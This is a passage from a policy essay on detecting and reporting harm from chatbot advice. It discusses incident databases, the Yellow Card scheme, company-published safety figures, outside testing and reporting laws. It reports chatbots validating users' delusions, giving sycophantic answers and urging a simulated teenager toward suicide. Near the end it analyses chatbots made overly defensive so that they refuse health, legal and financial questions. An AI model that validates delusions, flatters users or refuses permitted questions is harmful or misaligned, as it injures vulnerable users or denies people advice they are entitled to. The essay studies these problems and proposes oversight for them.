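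The field for what the person would have done without AI changes the estimate of harm in the financial case. A quarter of the pension is tax-free, which leaves £45,000 to tax on top of her £30,000 salary. Much of that falls into the 40% band, so the tax comes to £13,946. If she had spread the withdrawals over three years, she would have stayed in the 20% band and paid £9,000. The advice therefore cost her the difference, about £4,950.

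The health report is the stronger of the two because it includes a transcript, though dehydration can also raise lithium levels. Neither report needs to prove the cause. If 15 more pharmacists described the same missing warning, the company could ask the same version of its chatbot the question and check its answer. It could also correct the fault for every user within days, much faster than recalling a drug.

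The people running the scheme must be able to identify whoever files a report, so that they can ask for missing details. They can still keep the reporter's identity confidential. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some reporting systems allow confidential or anonymous reports to encourage people to come forward. Confidential reports are preferable here because staff can't follow up on anonymous ones.

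### The existing collections

Three public collections already gather suspected harm from AI, all of them voluntary:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Human Line Project form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Submissions from the public, which editors review | Software that searches the news | Web form for affected people and those close to them |
| Size | More than 1,000 incidents involving all kinds of AI | Thousands of entries involving all kinds of AI | 237 responses in six months, 185 of them usable |
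| Duplicates | Editors group articles about one incident | Software groups articles about one event | Researchers removed them by hand |
| Reliance on news | Heavy | Almost total | Low, though publicity may prompt people to write |

Reiter says the AI Incident Database is much larger than Human Line but less carefully edited. He thinks both have very uneven coverage, because nobody has to report and most people have never heard of them.

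Collections that depend on the news have no consistent unit to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes entries with AI-written summaries and labels. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* treats the Danish study of psychiatric notes, which found 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, as one incident. A lawsuit about one person would also be one incident. Counting entries would mostly measure what journalists chose to write about. The entries can also overstate the evidence. According to this entry's explanation, chatbot use "directly led" to worsening illness, a stronger claim than the Danish researchers made.

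The Psychiatric Times report has a related problem because it mixes real users with tests in its collection of harms, which involve about 30 chatbots and come from academic papers and the news. In one test, a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy, and several chatbots urged him to kill himself. The test revealed a serious hazard, but a drug regulator would not accept it as a case because there was no patient.

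The Human Line form comes closest to drug reporting. It collects an age, a platform, a type of harm and the reporter's relationship to the person. The reports describe serious consequences, including job loss (17% of reports) and death by suicide (four reports). Raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, and in about half of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs.

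The design of the form may have shaped some of these results. The version for friends and relatives includes a question about whether the person said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions. It lists four platforms, including ChatGPT and Character.AI, but anyone reporting Claude or Gemini has to choose "other" and type the name. It includes no question about which version of the chatbot the person used and no request for a transcript. Human Line removed all contact details before sharing the data, which protected people's privacy but prevented the researchers from following up. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and make no claim about how common the harm is.

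### Extending the Yellow Card to AI

The Yellow Card scheme already accepts some reports about AI. *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014), a British government web page, says people can report a medical device that injures or almost injures someone, or leads to a wrong diagnosis. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* quotes MHRA guidance that covers symptom checkers whose users may decide whether to seek care based on the result. But ChatGPT's makers say it isn't for diagnosis or treatment, so it probably falls outside the scheme, no matter how many people use it as a symptom checker.

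Awareness is also low. In 2025 the MHRA urged family doctors to report every suspected inaccuracy in the AI tools they use, including software that writes up appointments. It had found no reports about such software in its database. One doctor commented that nobody reports a mistake they have corrected in the first draft of their own notes, and asked why AI should be different. This is a fair objection to asking for every error, so a scheme for the public would do better to ask for reports of harm and of near misses in which somebody had begun to act on the advice.

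The MHRA set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, which received 761 responses to its call for evidence. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that some health professionals didn't know the Yellow Card scheme already covered AI devices. One wanted a similar central system for reporting AI errors, misdiagnoses and incorrect treatment recommendations. Professionals also blamed heavy workloads for under-reporting, so a long new form could reduce reporting further.

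The commission published its recommendations in September 2026, and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists improving the Yellow Card scheme among them. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that the public should be able to search for safety information on particular AI devices, including adverse incidents. This would be useful, provided the search page showed the number of users beside the number of reports. The government has promised a formal response. Marshall's *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information* (2026) reports that in October the MHRA also committed to simpler Yellow Card reporting. The MHRA is still seeking ideas from medical and pharmacy students on how the scheme could better detect harm from AI devices, through its *Patient safety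 essay competition* (2026).

Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card scheme to mental health harm from AI. Doctors would detect and describe cases, a reporting channel would collect them, researchers and developers would work out what went wrong, and regulators would check that somebody had fixed it. They argue convincingly that no one group can do this alone, because doctors see the patients and companies have the conversation records. They also acknowledge a lack of data on the many people who use chatbots intensively without apparent harm. A reporting scheme would not supply those data.

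A cheaper first step would be to add one question to the existing form for medicines, asking whether advice from AI, a website or another person affected how the patient took the drug. The man with lithium poisoning already qualifies for a Yellow Card report because he reacted badly to a combination of medicines, but the current form would record only the drugs. Answers to the extra question would also allow the comparison between chatbots and other sources. The form would still miss people who delayed a diagnosis without taking any medicine. The woman who withdrew her pension would also still have nowhere to report her loss, since the MHRA does not deal with tax and the Financial Ombudsman Service considers AI advice outside its remit.

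## What companies and regulators would have to monitor and report

The woman who withdrew her pension had no transcript of the advice, but the company behind the chatbot may still have one. The company may also know which version of the chatbot answered her and what she had told it in earlier conversations. It can examine data from all its users, including the many who came to no harm, while doctors, courts and ombudsmen see only the people who come to them.

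### What companies have published

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show signs of three problems in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
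| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asking outside clinicians to review its definitions, and searching real conversations for matches.

The search makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some people who are fine and misses some who are not, and with signs this rare, small error rates matter a lot. These invented detectors both flag 0.07% of a million users:

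| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really show signs | 500 | 1,300 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 650 |
| Flagged wrongly | 300 | 50 |
| Total flagged | 700 | 700 |

OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off but gives neither error rate, so the true share could be well above or below 0.07%. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a rise or fall in next year's figure might result from a change in those methods.

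OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the responses that broke its own guidelines by 65–80% in these areas. The reduction is encouraging, but the estimate measures the quality of the advice by the company's own standard. Experts often disagree about whether a response is good. The psychiatrists and psychologists who graded more than 1,800 responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

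*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, by company staff and outside researchers. They used a privacy-preserving tool to check 1.5 million conversations for the potential to distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more common when people discussed relationships or health.

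In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got higher approval than average. A company that looked for harmful advice in conversations that users rated thumbs-down would therefore miss much of it.

### From the conversation to the outcome

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm because conversations seldom record what people did next. Some users did return to say they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. But if a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion and he never writes again, the company can't tell whether he recovered or died.

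Reading a conversation alongside the user's earlier ones can help identify risky advice. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated about one in five of the health conversations high-risk. When the judge also received a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for example, may be safe for most people but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder a month earlier.

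The one-in-five figure depends partly on conversation length, because each conversation took the score of its worst reply. If each reply had an independent 3% chance of being risky, about 19% of conversations with seven replies would contain at least one risky reply (1 − 0.97⁷). The high-risk share also rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but people may have had longer conversations with newer models or asked them harder questions. No clinician checked the ratings, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe them as measures of risk, not of actual harm.

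To measure harm, researchers would have to join conversations to records of what happened. A study could work like this:

1. Users agree in advance to share their conversations and their health records.
2. An independent body matches the two sets of records, then replaces names with codes.
3. Researchers analyse the matched records on a secure system and publish only totals.

Chen and colleagues did this on a small scale in the Chinese hospital, where they had conversation logs for 956 individual visits. More than 80% of the conversations consisted of a single question and answer, which made the advice fairly easy to classify.

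A larger study could be done with 50,000 volunteers. If each made 20 health decisions a year with a chatbot, the study would cover a million decisions a year, and 400 of those would end in injury at the invented rates used earlier. The volunteers would have to consent beforehand, because a study that asked afterwards would miss everyone who had died. People who volunteer may be more careful than other users, so the study would be better at comparing safe and unsafe answers than at estimating a national total.

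The matching is easier for lawsuits because most American court files are public. A litigant's chatbot history could also show whether she had already decided to sue when she first asked for advice, which court records can't show.

### Testing chatbots from outside

Researchers who lack a company's data can pose as users, but this is harder than it sounds. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried to find out whether chatbots give different health advice to different people. They created simulated users who varied in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and met five barriers:

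- Question design: simple factual questions got stable answers, while sycophancy emerged only over several turns.
- User profiles: companies do not disclose whether location, cookies, past conversations or a paid subscription affect the answers, and researchers can't always reset a chatbot to a clean state.
- Access: terms of service, usage limits and software that blocks bots all restrict large-scale testing. Companies offer developers a separate channel for automated questions, but it may lack the memory and safety features of the public product.
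- Evaluation: an answer can be accurate and still reassure someone too much. AI judges can grade many answers, but they may share the faults of the chatbot they are grading.
- Stability: companies change their products without notice, so nobody can reliably repeat a test.

There are four proposed remedies. Companies would disclose which kinds of information about a user can affect health answers, and would label each version and publish meaningful changes. They would also let independent researchers test the public product at scale without fear of a ban or a lawsuit, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. They would monitor health answers after release and report on them periodically.

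These proposals are sensible, and the first three would cost companies fairly little. But none of them solves the evaluation problem, because even a researcher with full access would need clinicians to decide whether an answer was too reassuring. Gorijavolu and colleagues give no figures for how often each barrier stopped them, so it is hard to tell which proposal matters most.

Donated chat histories already overcome some of the barriers. They contain real users' questions, and ChatGPT's exports include information about which model answered. But a model's name doesn't reveal changes to its hidden instructions, and a donated history can't show what the chatbot would have told someone else.

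### Monitoring by capability

People ask chatbots about almost anything, so a company monitoring its own chatbot has to decide what to look for. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests organising the work by capability, such as summarising, translating or refusing dangerous requests, instead of checking each task separately.

One example is a hospital that uses the same model to summarise patients' stays, write up appointments and draft discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Combining the errors from all three tasks shows that they occur when the input is too long, and the hospital can fix all three by shortening it.

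The same idea could work for consumer advice. One useful capability is asking for missing details before answering. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 conversations a week about each of three topics, and an update makes the chatbot slightly worse at this:

| Topic | Failures in a normal week | Failures after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 10 | 16 |
| Tenancy disputes | 10 | 16 |
| Pensions | 10 | 16 |
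| Total | 30 | 48 |

Chance alone would produce 16 or more failures in a given topic about 5% of the time, so a company that tracked dozens of topics would often see such rises. A total of 48 or more would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time.

Kellogg and colleagues, however, wrote for health organisations, which know what they are using a model for and employ people who can correct it. In their system, AI judges screen many outputs and people review the ones the judges flag. A consumer company could copy that, but its reviewers would often lack the facts they needed. A hospital can compare a summary with the patient's notes, but a company can't check whether a user who says he takes no other medicines is right. Capability monitoring is a good way to find faults in the advice, but it needs something like the matched records to show which faults injure people.

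### What the law requires

Several laws already require companies to report harm, but most of them miss general-purpose chatbots:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Does it cover a general-purpose chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 in urgent cases | Only if its intended use makes it a device |
| EU medical device rules | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Only if its intended purpose makes it a device |
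| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Usually not |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes, if its model is in this class |
| California's companion chatbot law | Number of referrals to crisis services | Yearly, from July 2027 | If it can act as a companion |

The American device rule is stricter than the table suggests. According to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the duty begins when a manufacturer learns from any source that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must then investigate, and must report anything it could find out by testing the device or contacting whoever reported the problem. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives the five-day deadline for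 events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

If this rule applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to look for the missing transcript once it heard about the man with bromism. The rule doesn't apply because OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't for diagnosis or treatment. Congress has also exempted some decision-support software from device law, but according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the exemption covers software for health professionals who can check the basis of a recommendation. A chatbot for patients would not qualify, so OpenAI could not rely on the exemption if the FDA accepted Martin and Peile's argument that the company intends ChatGPT for diagnosis.

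The FDA has shown little interest in regulating software that simply provides information, like ChatGPT or Google. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said of such software that "we're not going to outrun that lion," but added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns (MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables Decision Support Tools*).

The FDA's August discussion paper considers closer monitoring of generative AI that counts as a medical device. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options as repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. In exchange, the agency might accept more uncertainty before a product's release. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in the past and that some of the monitoring may need new legal powers. According to Covington, developers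 of the underlying models could also give the FDA information about them, but only voluntarily.

The EU's AI Act includes a reporting duty for high-risk systems. This category covers listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and some regulated products, including many medical devices. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The proposed delay matters little for public chatbots, since a chatbot does not become high-risk merely because somebody asks it about chest pain.

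The Act's separate duty for the most powerful general-purpose models is more relevant. It has applied since August 2025 and covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. A death after bad medical advice could plausibly qualify. But the company will usually be the first to judge whether its model played a part, and researchers can't count the reports unless somebody publishes them.

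California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to count how often they refer users to crisis services. That count will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean more users are in danger or the chatbot has become better at detecting danger. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but it covers catastrophic risks rather than bad advice to one person.

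In law and finance, the duty to report mostly depends on whether the provider is licensed. A British firm with FCA authorisation must regularly report how many complaints it receives, while a company whose chatbot gives similar guidance without authorisation does not have to. Bar authorities investigate complaints about lawyers but not about software. Britain tightened its surveillance rules for medical devices in June 2025, but it seems to have no reporting duty for general-purpose chatbots that people use for health, legal or financial advice.

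### Supervision that loosens in stages

Regulators can monitor AI advice much more closely when they approve it for one narrow purpose. As an invented example, suppose a state let an AI prescribe hay fever treatments without a doctor's visit, under supervision that loosened in stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 200 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
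| Up to the 1,000th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After the 1,000th | Checks a weekly sample |

This design would provide much of the information that researchers lack about ChatGPT. The state would know which product gave the advice and what it was for, and a physician would see every early decision, including the harmless ones.

By the rule of three, 1,000 decisions without a serious error would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.3%. The later samples might also be slow to reveal a problem. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the chance of finding an error would be only 18% in the first week, rising to 87% within ten weeks. The physician could also judge only whether a prescription was reasonable, since the check wouldn't show whether the patient got better.

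According to MedTech Dive, the FDA is trying a looser approach with a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts some digital health companies from authorisation before release while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

Neither model could cover everything people ask ChatGPT. But a company could use similar stages to release a new feature for questions about medicines, and have clinicians read the first few hundred conversations from users who had agreed to the review.

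### Whether reporting should be compulsory

Reiter wants governments to require chatbot companies to report safety problems. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. AI advice seriously harms some people in ways that tests before release will miss.
2. Companies learn about some of these cases and hold the best evidence about them.
3. If reporting is voluntary, companies will leave out many of the cases.
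4. Regulators who received the reports could find and correct faults that would otherwise continue.
5. The harm they prevented would outweigh the costs, including any useful advice that people lost.
6. Governments should therefore require companies to report serious harm.

The first two premises are fairly secure. On the third, Reiter points out that companies treat usage and feedback data as commercially sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic have published some unflattering figures, which suggests that companies don't hide everything. But the two companies chose what to measure and when to publish, and neither set of figures includes injuries.

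The fourth premise depends on who reads the reports. A regulator could spot that several chatbots share a fault, which no single company can see. But it could also fail to act on the reports, particularly if it lacks staff who understand the models. Au Yeung and colleagues note that regulators today have the opposite problem, with enforcement powers "but no signal to act on".

Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise, and the most obvious drawback is the loss of privacy. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT logs, found explicit personal health information in about 21% of conversations. Of those conversations, 8.6% named a specific hospital or doctor, and 8.1% disclosed a stigmatised matter such as a mental illness or a sexually transmitted infection. People who expect a government to read their conversations may stop asking about such things.

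If companies had to investigate and report only after someone complained, they wouldn't need to search everyone's conversations. The company would retrieve the relevant conversation, ask the user's permission to share it where possible, and remove names. This would protect privacy well but miss people who never complain. It would also give companies a reason to make complaining difficult, because they wouldn't have to report problems they didn't know about. Requiring every large company to review a random sample of conversations and publish the totals would weaken that incentive but reduce privacy somewhat.

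The financial cost seems easier to justify for large companies. A company that received 10,000 plausible complaints a year and spent $500 investigating each would spend $5 million. A small developer would have fewer complaints but would still need staff and procedures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber was writing about medical devices and supports some regulation of them, so its warning is a better argument for exempting small developers than for imposing no duty at all.

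A more serious problem is that a badly drafted reporting duty could overwhelm the regulator with uninformative reports. If OpenAI had to report every user who showed signs of suicidal planning, it would send about 1.2 million reports a week, while the FDA receives nearly two million drug reports from industry in a year. Most of the users OpenAI reported would also have been at risk without ChatGPT. The duty should cover serious outcomes that somebody suspects particular advice contributed to, and each report should include the minimum details described earlier. Companies could report the other warning signs as totals, along with the error rates of their detectors.

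The hardest objection to answer is that companies would make their chatbots refuse too much. A user who follows bad advice may generate a report, but one who gets no advice and has a stroke at home almost certainly won't. Take the earlier example of 10,000 users, in which the chatbot hurt 40 people and spared 60. Suppose that a more defensive version hurts 10 and spares 20:

| | Hurt by the advice | Spared by the advice | Total bad outcomes |
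|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Original chatbot | 40 | 60 | 140 |
| Defensive chatbot | 10 | 20 | 150 |

Reportable harm falls by three quarters, and ten more people have a bad outcome.

A law on chatbots could let companies report an injury while denying that their product caused it, as American rules already do for medical devices. This would help, but a company that fears lawsuits or bad headlines would still be tempted to make its chatbot refuse questions. Regulators could counter this by requiring companies to publish how often their chatbots decline health, legal and financial questions, and by having clinicians and lawyers judge a sample of those refusals as strictly as they judge bad advice. They could also ask for a randomised comparison before a company made its chatbot much more cautious, because reports of harm alone would make the more cautious version look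 like a success.
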